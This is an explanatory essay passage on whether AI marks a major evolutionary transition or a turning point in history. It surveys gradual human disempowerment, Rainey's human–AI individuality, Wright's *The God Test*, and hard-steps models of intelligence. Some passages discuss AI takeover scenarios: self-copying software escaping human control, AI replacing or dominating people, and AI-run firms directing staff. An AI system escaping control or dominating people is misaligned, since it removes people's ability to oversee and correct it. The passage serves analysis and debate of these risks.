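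Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if developers could make each AI follow its owner's intentions at little extra cost. People with loyal and capable AI advisers could learn from them that they were losing control and ask what to do about it. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that understanding the problem may not be enough, because anyone who slows down alone will lose ground to competitors.

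Both points are reasonable, and the answer probably differs between companies and countries. A parliament can require every company it governs to keep people in certain roles, so that none loses by complying, but it can't bind a foreign army. People could also keep their income without working, as shareholders or through taxes on AI companies, but only while governments enforced their rights, and those governments would no longer need their labour. It should be easier to set these rules while voters and workers still have bargaining power than after they have lost it.

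Gradual disempowerment also needs fewer generations than Bostrom's scenario. Companies imitate successful rivals within a few years, so a practice can spread quickly if it saves enough money. The forecast depends mainly on how large the savings are and whether customers or the law penalize companies for leaving people out.

### When selection decides and when early decisions do

Selection is most useful for predicting the outcome when rivals can keep entering, nobody can hold a position securely, generations are short, and the values at stake are a disadvantage during the competition itself. Starting conditions then make little difference. With a 1% advantage per generation, a type that begins as one in a million needs about 1,390 generations to reach half the population, only three times as many as one that begins as one in a hundred. Software that copied and changed itself without human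 control, in a world with no effective means of removing it, would come close to meeting these conditions.

Early decisions predict the outcome best when the first claimants can keep what they take and pass on their goals faithfully, or when a binding agreement removes the reward for putting expansion ahead of everything else. In either case, the original distribution of power matters more than small differences in growth, because those differences never have time to build up.

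Fast competition on Earth might also determine which AIs, companies or governments can settle space, and secure borders might then preserve whatever values the winners had. In that case Hanson would be right about how the winners emerged, but wrong that evolution would keep shaping them. The most useful time to agree on rules would be before the first ships leave, while the rules could still be enforced against everyone who might break them.

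## Testing the claim that AI is a major transition in evolution

The forecasts about the far future assume familiar kinds of competitors, such as firms, AI systems and colonists. Evolution has occasionally produced a new kind of competitor by combining old ones. For example, single cells joined to make animals, and selection then acted on whole animals. Biologists call such events major transitions, and some think AI could bring about the next one.

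### What counts as a major transition

The idea goes back to a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In a paper from the same year, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, started from a puzzle. Evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect lineages to become more complex, yet animals are more complex than bacteria. They suggested that a few rare events had produced the increase by changing how living things store information and pass it on. Three features recur in many of these events:

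- Units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.
- The parts divide the labour, so that together they can do things they couldn't do separately.
- Information passes between generations in a new way.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut the original list of eight transitions to seven. He folded the origin of chromosomes into the origin of cells and added plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. He dropped sex, because a mating pair doesn't become part of a larger organism or give birth to more mating pairs.

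| Origin of | What came together | New way of passing on information |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Genes that had copied themselves separately | Genes enclosed in one cell, later linked in chromosomes |
| Genetic code and bacteria-like cells | Networks of cooperating molecules | A code in which genes specify proteins |
| Complex cells | Two unlike microbes | Genes from both partners |
| Plastids | A complex cell and a bacterium that lived on sunlight | A further set of genes, some of which moved to the nucleus |
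| Plants, animals and fungi | Related cells | Settings that control which genes a cell uses |
| Insect colonies and similar societies | Related animals | Signals and social learning |
| Human societies with language | People, many of them unrelated | Language with complex grammar |

Szathmáry says nobody ever claimed that every major transition has every feature. This makes the theory flexible, but it is also harder to say what would disqualify a candidate such as AI.

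### The origin of the complex cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi are much more complex than bacteria. They descend from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a microbe that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon and evolved into mitochondria, which release energy from food.

This case has all three features. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that multiplied on their own, but they can now multiply only inside a cell. They supply energy, while the nucleus holds most of the genes and controls the cell. When the cell divides, mitochondrial and nuclear genes pass to the daughter cells together. Szathmáry reports an emerging consensus that the extra energy allowed complex cells to evolve many more genes than bacteria could.

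Biologists still disagree about whether the host could engulf food before it acquired mitochondria. Some think it could, and that it took in the bacterium this way. Others argue that engulfing food needed so much energy that mitochondria must have come first. In 2015 Szathmáry thought the picture was less clear than it had been 20 years earlier.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) apply a narrower test. They count only events in which a group became a new kind of individual, so they exclude language and the genetic code. The group's members must be unable to reproduce outside it, and they must have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism.

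Many close partnerships don't qualify as major transitions because their members don't fully depend on each other or have too much conflict. Slime moulds are single cells that gather into one body when conditions are harsh, but they can live apart for many generations. *Melipona* bees can't reproduce without a colony, but 5 to 14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. People and their gut microbes fail on both counts, and so do human societies. Szathmáry concedes that human groups are too short-lived to qualify in a purely biological sense, but he includes them because of language and the large-scale cooperation it made possible.

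The two main claims about AI draw on different parts of this theory. Szathmáry and his co-authors emphasise a new way of carrying information, while the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey emphasises a new kind of individual.

### Evolvable AI as a new medium for evolution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could mark "a shift in the units and substrates of evolution", or a possible "Life 2.0". A substrate here is the material that carries inherited information, which is mainly DNA in living things and would be code and weights in evolvable AI. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned of a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

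In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks summarises the evidence others have offered that AI is a major transition in evolution. AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it harder to say what counts as a single AI.

Software passes on information in an unusual way. A copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training, whereas a child has to learn to read from scratch. But people still control most of this copying, and a new medium isn't enough to make a major transition. Writing and printing also changed what one generation could pass to the next, and neither is on Szathmáry's list.

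There is also no sign yet of formerly independent units joining. A team of coding agents may divide up a job so thoroughly that no member could finish it alone, but the agents never reproduced independently, since a person or another program started each of them. A closer match would be programs that once copied themselves separately and could now do so only together, because one obtained computing power, another paid the bills and a third wrote the copies.

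Evolvable AI may better fit another category in Szathmáry's 2015 paper, the "filial transition", in which a new evolving system arises inside an existing organism, such as the nervous system or the immune system. AI that evolved by itself would similarly have arisen inside human culture. But Szathmáry described filial transitions as a major unresolved issue and put none on his list of major transitions. Even if AI became a new evolving population, its emergence would not clearly be the same kind of event as the origin of the complex cell.

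### Complexity and teamwork in ordinary evolution

Brooks objects that the trends Müller and colleagues describe also occur, on a smaller scale, in ordinary evolution. He concludes that they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

A model that Szathmáry mentions shows why growing complexity is weak evidence of a major transition. Suppose every lineage starts with a complexity of 1, the lowest that life allows. At each step, half the lineages gain one unit and half lose one, except that a lineage at 1 that would lose a unit stays at 1. The average rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 2, so it doubles in three steps without any selection for complexity or any transition.

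AI doesn't grow by chance in this way, because developers deliberately build larger systems. But that growth is the developers' doing, so it doesn't support the case for a transition. Teamwork doesn't support it either, because it is common in nature. Wolves hunt together and share the care of pups, yet a wolf can leave its pack and breed elsewhere. West and colleagues conclude that cooperative vertebrates meet neither of their two conditions for a major transition.

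Brooks thinks AI could cause a major transition. He says a new realm of intelligent life would qualify, as would a partnership between people and machines that produced a new kind of individual. Rainey has worked out the second possibility in detail.

### People and AI as one individual

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks people are very unlikely to merge into something like a bee colony. That would require a single breeding line, or rules so burdensome to individuals that people would break them unless someone kept enforcing them. He thinks a union of humans and AI would be much easier to bring about.

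Selection could act on such a union only if pairs of a person and an AI met Lewontin's conditions as pairs, so new pairs would have to resemble the ones they came from. This could happen without the AI entering the human genome. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their child's, so that children would inherit their parents' AI alongside their genes. Some parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

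Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold, because it lets a group evolve as a unit before the group can do so by itself. He illustrates it with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed green and the other red. They put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start new communities, and discarded the rest.

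The green strain grew faster, and when the experimenters chose communities at random, it had taken over every one after 35 rounds. When they chose by colour, yellow communities survived, because selection among communities overcame the green strain's advantage within them.

Rainey expects that bacteria under such selection would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance themselves, so the experimenters could stop choosing. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment didn't get that far. He expects people and AI to become dependent on each other in a similar way, until the law is no longer necessary.

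Rainey describes these transitions as "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but the evolution could take much longer. At 25 years per human generation, 35 rounds would take 875 years. He answers that AI differs from older tools such as hammers because it learns from its user and responds at once, which should make dependence grow faster. People can come to rely on AI within a few years, but that is a habit each person acquires separately, not an inherited inability to live or reproduce without AI.

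Inheritance is currently the weakest part of the comparison. Rainey notes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if mothers were the only source of those microbes, but people pick up microbes from their surroundings throughout life. AI spreads even more freely, since a company can send the same update to millions of users overnight. A child's assistant may have more in common with a stranger's than with the one the child's parents used 20 years earlier.

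How partners pass from one generation to the next also affects whether their interests would align. As West and colleagues explain, a microbe that passes only from parent to child can spread only by helping its host reproduce. An AI company can earn as much from a childless customer as from one with five children. Its products therefore face little pressure to help users have families, and some pressure to keep users online.

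### Dependence is not enough

Rainey returned to the subject with Michael Hochberg, another evolutionary biologist, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), which argues that growing interdependence could eventually make humans and AI one individual on which selection acts. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that they see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, careers and access to education, and in people's increasing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In the future they describe, humans would handle reproduction and supply energy while AI managed information.

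These signs show that AI affects human lives, and perhaps how many children people have, but not that people and AI reproduce as a unit. West and colleagues point out that every organism depends on others. A lion needs zebras to eat and the zebras need grass, but the three are not one organism.

### A tool that becomes a part

Most accounts of major transitions begin with separate lineages that join. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks what happens when one of the parts begins as something a lineage made. He calls the result an autogenic transition if the product becomes a regular part of what parents pass to offspring, so that selection can act on the combination.

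Products of evolution usually do not become new individuals. An extra copy of a gene may gain a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Human tools and languages change how people live without creating a new individual. Occasionally, though, a product escapes the organism or group it came from. The facial tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils began as the cells of one animal and now evolve as a separate, parasitic lineage. In some laboratory populations of microbes, mutant cells that at first exploited their group came to act as the seeds of new groups.

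Rainey considers three ways in which AI might follow such a path:

- **AI that lasts without reproducing.** Central systems could shape who has children and how those children live. This would change human evolution, but on its own it wouldn't create a new individual.
- **AI that reproduces separately.** People could form partnerships with evolving AI lineages, as the archaeon did with the bacterium. The partners' interests might conflict, so something would have to keep them aligned.
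- **AI that children inherit.** This is the arrangement Rainey proposed in 2023, and he considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

He adds a faster possibility involving businesses. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually have offspring that resemble them. If an AI held all of a company's routines, records and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to another city, where it would recruit staff and run a very similar company. Competition might then favour the companies best at producing others like themselves, and those companies would keep the employees who did what the AI told them.

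Such companies could multiply in months, much faster than people reproduce. But their employees could still resign, work elsewhere and raise families, so the companies would fail West and colleagues' test. They could form an evolving population of great economic importance without absorbing people into a new organism.

Rainey warns that if people and AI did become one individual, people wouldn't necessarily control it just because they had invented AI. In the complex cell, the archaeon's side became the controlling nucleus, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondria, which supply energy. People could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that such a combination wouldn't automatically have a single mind, which would require further kinds of organisation.

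### How the two claims score

The scores below are rough judgements. The first three rows are the features of Szathmáry's transitions, the next two come from the stricter idea of an evolutionary individual, and the last is Szathmáry's requirement for calling a transition major.

| Criterion | Evolvable AI | Human–AI individual |
|---|---|---|
| Units that reproduced alone now reproduce only as part of a whole | Not met: people assemble the teams, and the members never reproduced alone | Not met: people have children without AI |
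| Parts divide the labour | Partly met: agents in a team specialise | Partly met: people maintain AI and use it for information, but can do without it |
| Information passes on in a new way | Partly met: copies keep what a model has learned, but people control most copying | Partly met: some accounts and devices pass from parent to child |
| The whole varies, reproduces and passes on its traits | Partly met: programs that breed agents do this under human control | Not met: pairs don't produce similar pairs |
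| Little conflict among the parts | Unknown: no such whole exists yet | Not met: what keeps users online may harm them |
| Many new forms of life descend from it | Unknown | Unknown |

Szathmáry says a population is "definitely on its way" to a major transition if three conditions are present, even in rudimentary form: units that used to reproduce independently are joining together, they gain from cooperating, and they pass on information in a new way. Neither candidate meets the first condition. The human–AI individual is further from a transition because it would also need a reliable way of passing AI from parents to children.

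Evolvable AI would do better under a looser standard. Human society is on Szathmáry's list largely because of language, so someone could argue that software belongs there for similar reasons. But that dispute would be about how to draw up the list, and we would learn nothing new about AI by settling it.

### What the label would predict

Even if AI were a major transition, nobody could use that fact to predict when its effects will occur. Brooks counts seven or eight transitions in nearly four billion years, or about one every 500 million years, which is too slow a rate to help forecast a technology that changes every few months. The transitions also moved at very different speeds. Szathmáry traces the beginnings of language to *Homo erectus*, which appeared about two million years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a sunlight-capturing bacterium about 60 million years ago, but Szathmáry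 still classes the result as a "limited" transition because its descendants haven't diversified much.

Szathmáry thinks no one can tell in advance whether a transition will be major or limited. More than 20 lineages have evolved multicellular bodies, but only plants, animals and fungi produced what he calls the spectacular forms. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports that he and Maynard Smith thought the transitions could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more.

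Past transitions don't settle what would happen to people either. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms of life usually go on living beside more complex ones. Bacteria are still abundant, billions of years after some of them became mitochondria. But most biologists think life based on RNA came before life based on DNA and proteins, and no free-living RNA-based organism is known to survive.

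Units that join the new whole have a different fate from those that stay outside. Mitochondria have been extremely successful numerically, with hundreds or thousands in many human cells, but they can't live on their own. Hochberg says a transition between humans and AI wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, a stable whole can be bad for its parts, as when a worker bee dies defending the hive.

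People might therefore live alongside evolving AI, become part of something larger or disappear, and all three outcomes have some precedent. Szathmáry warns that AI will replace or dominate people, but whether it does depends on what uncontrolled selection would do and whether people could stop it, not on whether the result is called a major transition.

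## Testing the claim that the history of life was heading towards AI

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith thought the major transitions could easily have failed to happen. In *The God Test*, Wright instead describes the same history as a story with a direction, which began with the origin of life and is now approaching "a kind of climax" with the arrival of AI. If he is right, AI was already a likely outcome billions of years ago.

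### From the first cells to global governance

Wright worked out much of the argument in an earlier book, *Nonzero* (1999). The title refers to what game theory calls non-zero-sum games, such as trade, in which both sides can gain, and both can lose if they fail to agree. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. According to Scialabba (2026), who reviewed *The God Test* for UnHerd, *Nonzero* argued that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, which in turn favours cooperation. For example, genes in the same body usually reach the next generation only if the whole body reproduces, so cooperation benefits them all. Writing, printing and railways later let people gain from the work of strangers.

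The new book extends this story to AI. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast interview, go through the main steps:

1. Cells joined to form larger organisms, and some of those organisms formed societies.
2. Humans began a second kind of evolution, of culture and technology, which has carried organisation up to the level of the planet.
3. AI is the first new kind of intelligence to rival our own. Laboratories, companies and countries are competing over it, so it could get out of control.
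4. A bioweapon or a self-copying hacking program would cross borders, so no country can protect itself through its own laws alone.

Wright concludes that countries need "global governance". He prefers that phrase to "world government" because he wants power to stay as decentralised as possible. He points out that if a world authority became totalitarian, no rival state would be left to oppose it. He compares the situation to a test that a god might set, in which people can be saved only if they behave better.

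The planetary scale of the story comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest and palaeontologist. In the 1920s he coined the word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, to describe the network of thought that communications technology was spreading around the Earth. He called it a "brain of brains", with human brains as its neurons. He believed evolution was drawing the whole universe towards a final unity, which he called the Omega Point.

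Wright keeps Teilhard's idea of the noosphere but calls his own worldview "more conventionally scientific", especially about biological evolution. He relies on natural selection and denies that any mystical force pushes life upwards. In 1947 Teilhard marvelled at how electronic computers would speed up thought, but he doesn't seem to have imagined that they might rival brains. Wright, by contrast, expects AIs to make up a growing share of the global brain's neurons. He leaves open whether there is any purpose behind this, and says people face the same challenge either way.

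However, the supposed endpoint of this history has changed. In *Creationism For Liberals* (The New Republic, 2009), the biologist Jerry Coyne described the internet as the grand climax of Wright's *Nonzero*. Wright may have been early rather than wrong, since today's AI models learned from text on the internet. But his theory did not predict AI, because it fits either endpoint equally well.

### Other cosmic timelines

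Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, tells a similar story on a larger scale. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described four stages of the universe, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed beings. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting the last stage. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand what they make and change it deliberately. Today's large models fit this description of design badly, because their developers understand little of what happens inside them.

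The inventor Ray Kurzweil divided history into six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first four, information is stored in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. Kurzweil supported this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present.

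Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, objected that Kurzweil's curve depends on which milestones he chose. If someone picks one event from 4 billion years ago, one from 400 million, one from 40 million, and so on down to 40 years ago, each gap will be a tenth as long as the one before, whatever the events are. People tend to choose in roughly this way because they know far more about recent events and care more about them. Someone choosing this way in 1500 could have found history accelerating towards the printing press.

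Kurzweil answered by plotting 15 lists of milestones, most of them compiled by other people. That rules out the suspicion that he invented the pattern, but those people also lived in the present and could share the same bias. A list made for a different purpose shows no steady acceleration. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines five events that scientists often consider essential to human evolution: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that produces oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. These events are on average 840 million years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

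Computing power has grown very quickly by measures that don't depend on a choice of milestones. But those measures cover only decades, so they can't show that the history of life has been speeding up for billions of years.

### How complexity can rise without being favoured

Jacob Bacharach, who reviewed *The God Test* for The New Republic in August 2026, dismissed as "nonsense" the idea underlying Wright's story, that evolution moves in a direction or necessarily selects for complexity. He pointed out that bacteria, algae, worms and crabs are still here, that many simple creatures evolved recently, and that many complex ones are extinct.

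The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had made the same case for decades. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), he says that much of evolution leads towards simpler bodies. Gould explained the appearance of progress by comparing evolution to a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and the street. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so sooner or later he ends up in the street, although he is no more likely to step towards it than away from it. For life, the wall is the least complexity an organism can have.

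This is the same process as in Szathmáry's model. At every step, half the lineages at each level of complexity gain one unit and half lose one, but none can fall below 1. The table shows 1,024 lineages that all start at 1.

| Steps | Lineages at complexity 1 | Average complexity | Maximum complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 512 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 320 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 10 | 252 | 3.1 | 11 |

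The maximum level rises from 1 to 11, although no step favours complexity. After ten steps, 1 is still the most common level, about two thirds of the lineages are at 3 or below, and only one has reached 11.

This model is also the best reply to Bacharach. The survival of bacteria shows that life as a whole isn't trending towards complexity, but Wright's argument doesn't require it to. Only one lineage has to become intelligent enough to build AI, and maximum complexity can rise while most life stays simple.

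This reply has limits. In a model like this with a fixed number of lineages, maximum complexity eventually grows only with the square root of time, so reaching ten times the complexity takes about a hundred times as long. Greater complexity also doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence. The lineage at 11 might have an elaborate shell or life cycle but hardly any brain.

### Tests for a driven trend

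The biologist Daniel McShea developed tests for whether a trend is passive, as in Gould's model, or driven, meaning that increases are more common than decreases. One test compares ancestors with their descendants. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* explains that McShea recommended using only cases that are already more complex than average, because the lower limit on complexity makes increases look too common among simple organisms.

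Another of McShea's tests uses a smaller group that branched off well away from the wall. If 16 of the model's lineages start at complexity 7, four steps later six will be at 7, four each at 5 and 9, and one each at 3 and 11. The spread is symmetrical and the average is still 7. If real groups like this instead have a long tail of unusually complex species, as life as a whole does, the trend is probably driven. McShea also checked whether the minimum rises, since a driven trend should tend to make the simplest forms more complex too.

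In 1993 McShea compared the backbones of ancestral mammals with those of their descendants, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae differ from one another. He found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Later studies with more data contradict this result. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* covers mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejects both a random walk and a steady long-term drive. The best explanation was a series of shifts, with complexity settling around a new typical level after each one. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* also finds changes that were "directional and sustained".

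The study of cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released large amounts of oxygen, found a driven trend in some measures of genome complexity. Gould's random walk is therefore too simple as a general account, since trends can be driven in some groups and for some traits. But neither a varied backbone nor a complex genome is progress towards a mind. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* attributes the long dispute partly to the lack of a suitable measure of complexity, and researchers who measure different things can reach different answers.

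### Arms races and repeated inventions

Wright (1999), in *the accidental creationist*, argues, against Gould, that natural selection pushes life towards greater complexity. Gould had argued that species adapt to local conditions that change at random, such as the weather, so their evolution should be random too. Wright answers that much of a species' environment consists of other species, and when those become more complex, adapting to them often requires greater complexity as well. For example, the bombardier beetle evolved to mix chemicals inside its body and spray predators with the scalding result. Skunks and one species of mouse then evolved ways of making the beetle discharge its spray harmlessly before they eat it.

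Wright's best evidence is Harry Jerison's comparison of fossil brains. In North America, the brains of predators and the plant-eating mammals they hunted tended to grow relative to their bodies over tens of millions of years. The brains of comparable plant-eaters in South America hardly grew. Large flightless birds and other predators hunted these South American animals, although Wright says they faced no predators, so the difference could have another cause.

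Wright also argues that the human brain's growth over about three million years would have been an absurdly long run of luck in Gould's model. This is weaker evidence, because people picked out the human lineage after seeing how it turned out. In the table above, the single lineage at 11 rose at all ten steps. Any given lineage has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that, so among 1,024 lineages we would expect one to do it. Jerison's comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't start from the most successful lineage.

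Arms races don't always produce complexity. Coyne notes that natural selection has made parasites such as tapeworms simpler. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* argues that species gain new adaptations faster than they lose old ones, but only until their complexity reaches an equilibrium. This tendency could explain why life became more complex than bacteria, but it doesn't imply that complexity would keep increasing until people who build computers evolved.

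The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose early fossil work Gould celebrated, reached the opposite conclusion from Gould. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both evolved camera-like eyes, and a South American relative of marsupials evolved long fangs like those of sabre-toothed cats. Conway Morris argued that the number of workable solutions is small, so something like human intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like ours. He thought such planets might be extremely rare, though, and subtitled the book *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

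Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, and this convergence is good evidence that they evolve easily. The evidence is weaker for minds that can build technology, which have evolved only once as far as anyone knows. Mills and colleagues point out that many of the ingredients of such minds are common, including tool use in crows and octopuses, but nobody knows how likely a species is to combine them as humans did.

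Wright addresses this gap by comparing evolution to bingo. He agrees with Gould that humans are here "by the luck of the draw", but says that a bingo game will have a winner even though any particular player needs great luck to win. This distinguishes the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, which nobody thinks was inevitable, from the evolution of some highly intelligent species. But a game of bingo continues until somebody wins, and evolution on a planet might be more like a lottery in which most draws have no winning ticket.

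### Whether intelligence needed several lucky steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that most planets never produce intelligent life. He noticed that humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's life of about ten billion, although nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it never evolves on most planets, and where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

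Carter explained the delay by "hard steps", essential events that would usually take longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the average finishing point is therefore

*n* / (*n* + 1)

of the available time. That is halfway with one hard step and 80% of the way with four. Later models suggest that complex life on Earth has only one to two billion years left, so humans arrived 70–80% of the way through, which fits two to four hard steps. But one planet is a tiny sample, and other numbers would fit it almost as well.

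Mills and colleagues question whether any of the five popular candidates was really improbable. Biologists suspect that these events were hard because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations:

- **Lost evidence.** The event may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its sunlight-capturing parts separately from plants, and only three such species are known. If they had died out long ago, biologists would probably think this had happened only once.
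- **Competition from the first success.** The first lineage to make the change may have filled the available space and kept out later ones. Humans may have done this to other intelligent relatives, such as Neanderthals.
- **Changed conditions.** The first success may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis then filled the air with it.

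Oxygen levels may also explain why humans took so long to evolve. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need even more. The atmosphere reliably reached the level people need only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. On this view, complex life and then humans evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed, and Carter's coincidence can be explained without improbable steps.

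Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. The rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, in which case the luck would have been geological rather than biological. Telescopes could help settle the question. If the origin of life was the hard step, few Earth-like planets should show signs of life. If photosynthesis was the hard step, many should have life but few should have oxygen-rich air. Finding that oxygen-rich planets are common would support Wright's view, though it wouldn't test the later steps towards humans.

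Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that two other steps, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of language, were the hard ones. The genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, and cells build that machinery from instructions in their genes, so the code and the machinery had to develop together, through easily disrupted states. Similarly, words mean nothing until listeners share them. Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture supported by a mathematical analysis, so it doesn't establish how unlikely either step was. But if language was a rare accident, so was AI, because today's models were built by people who use language and were trained on what people wrote.

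Human existence can't show whether intelligence was likely to evolve, since every observer will find that it evolved on their own planet. Wright may be right that it was likely, but he argues for it more confidently than the evidence allows.

### Whether the story supports global governance

Cooperation is harder to find in evolution than complexity. Coyne objected that arms races are zero-sum, since every improvement in cheetahs is a loss for gazelles. Wright can reply that competition between groups rewards cooperation within them, as when male dolphins form alliances against other males. But because humanity as a whole has no rival, this doesn't explain how cooperation would grow beyond the largest competing group to include the whole planet.

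Wright hopes that AI itself can serve as the rival. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, reports that Wright compares AI to the aliens in the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, who tell humanity to put its affairs in order. Bacharach shares Wright's wish for stronger international institutions but doubts that a common threat will create them. He writes that nuclear war has threatened everyone for 80 years without making people wiser or more cooperative. That is too sweeping, since nuclear powers have agreed to limits on tests and weapons, but those agreements fall well short of the global community Wright wants.

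Other reviewers were kinder. Scialabba called the case for some international governance of AI obvious, but noted that the case for nuclear disarmament had been obvious too. Bayesian Investor thought the threat of disaster might help to unite people. But he found Wright's advice underwhelming given his talk of cosmic importance, and wished Wright had said more about specific policies.

The case for international rules doesn't depend on whether evolution was heading towards AI, because a pathogen designed with AI would cross borders either way. When Rozenshtein asked what the longer view adds, Wright said it conveys the scale of the change and helps people understand the forces behind it. The longer view may well persuade some readers to take AI seriously, but it doesn't help negotiators decide which systems to inspect or how to enforce a treaty.

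### Likely, important and good

Stories in which the history of life was heading towards AI often merge the claims that AI was likely, that it matters enormously, and that it is good or somehow meant to happen. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

How likely AI was depends on the starting point. Once many countries had computers, scientists and strong reasons to automate mental work, somebody was very likely to build it. Starting from the origin of life, the odds depend on whether evolution had to pass through hard steps, which is still disputed.

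An event can be important without having been likely. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs changed the history of life, though no evolutionary trend led to it. A long history doesn't make something important either. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence has been one of evolution's least successful strategies, since *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old while horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years. But this compares one species with a whole group of related ones, and humans are still alive, so we don't know how long the species will last. Mass and age also don't measure how quickly a species changes the planet, which is what makes humans unusual. Economic and historical evidence is a better guide than the fossil record to whether AI will change the planet as much.

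The claim that AI was meant to happen has the least support. In a passage of *Nonzero* that Coyne quotes, Wright says evolution has properties found in purposeful things, such as animals and robots, but not in rocks and rivers. He calls this evidence of purpose, though not proof. Having a direction can't be enough to show purpose, because rivers have a direction too. Wright would need to point to something that natural selection was unlikely to produce without a purpose, but he explains the growth of complexity by arms races, which don't require one.

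Even if the history of life had a purpose, that purpose need not be kind. Wright concedes that natural selection works through suffering and death, and cites the biologist George Williams's view that only a very bad god would use it. He also insists that people could fail the test that AI presents. Wright therefore rejects the idea that the direction of history is a reason to expect AI to turn out well.

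## Weighing the objections to calling AI a turning point in world history

Wright claims that AI is a turning point and that the history of life was heading towards it. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. According to The New Republic, he ranks AI above the start of farming. He also stressed to Lichtenberg that people are creating intelligence in a material that isn't based on carbon. But we can't tell from the material how different the future will be.

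### Three conditions for a turning point

A turning point can change the long-run future far more than other periods do only if its events have a large, lasting effect that would not have happened soon anyway.

Famous events can fail one of these conditions. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but the population recovered within about two centuries. Calculus has had enormous and lasting effects, but Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented it independently about ten years apart, so the world would still have had it by 1700 if either had died young.

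Several companies in the United States and China are building similar AI systems, so if one of them had never existed, the others would probably have got there within a few years. The invention of calculus likewise did not depend on a single inventor. It is less settled who will control these AI systems, what goals they will have and whether people will still be able to correct mistakes. Those outcomes could persist for a very long time if some form of lock-in is possible. But if the distant future would be the same whatever happened in the coming decades, those decades would not be a turning point, however eventful they were.

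### The odds against any one century

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, replied that this is very unlikely. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them for later.

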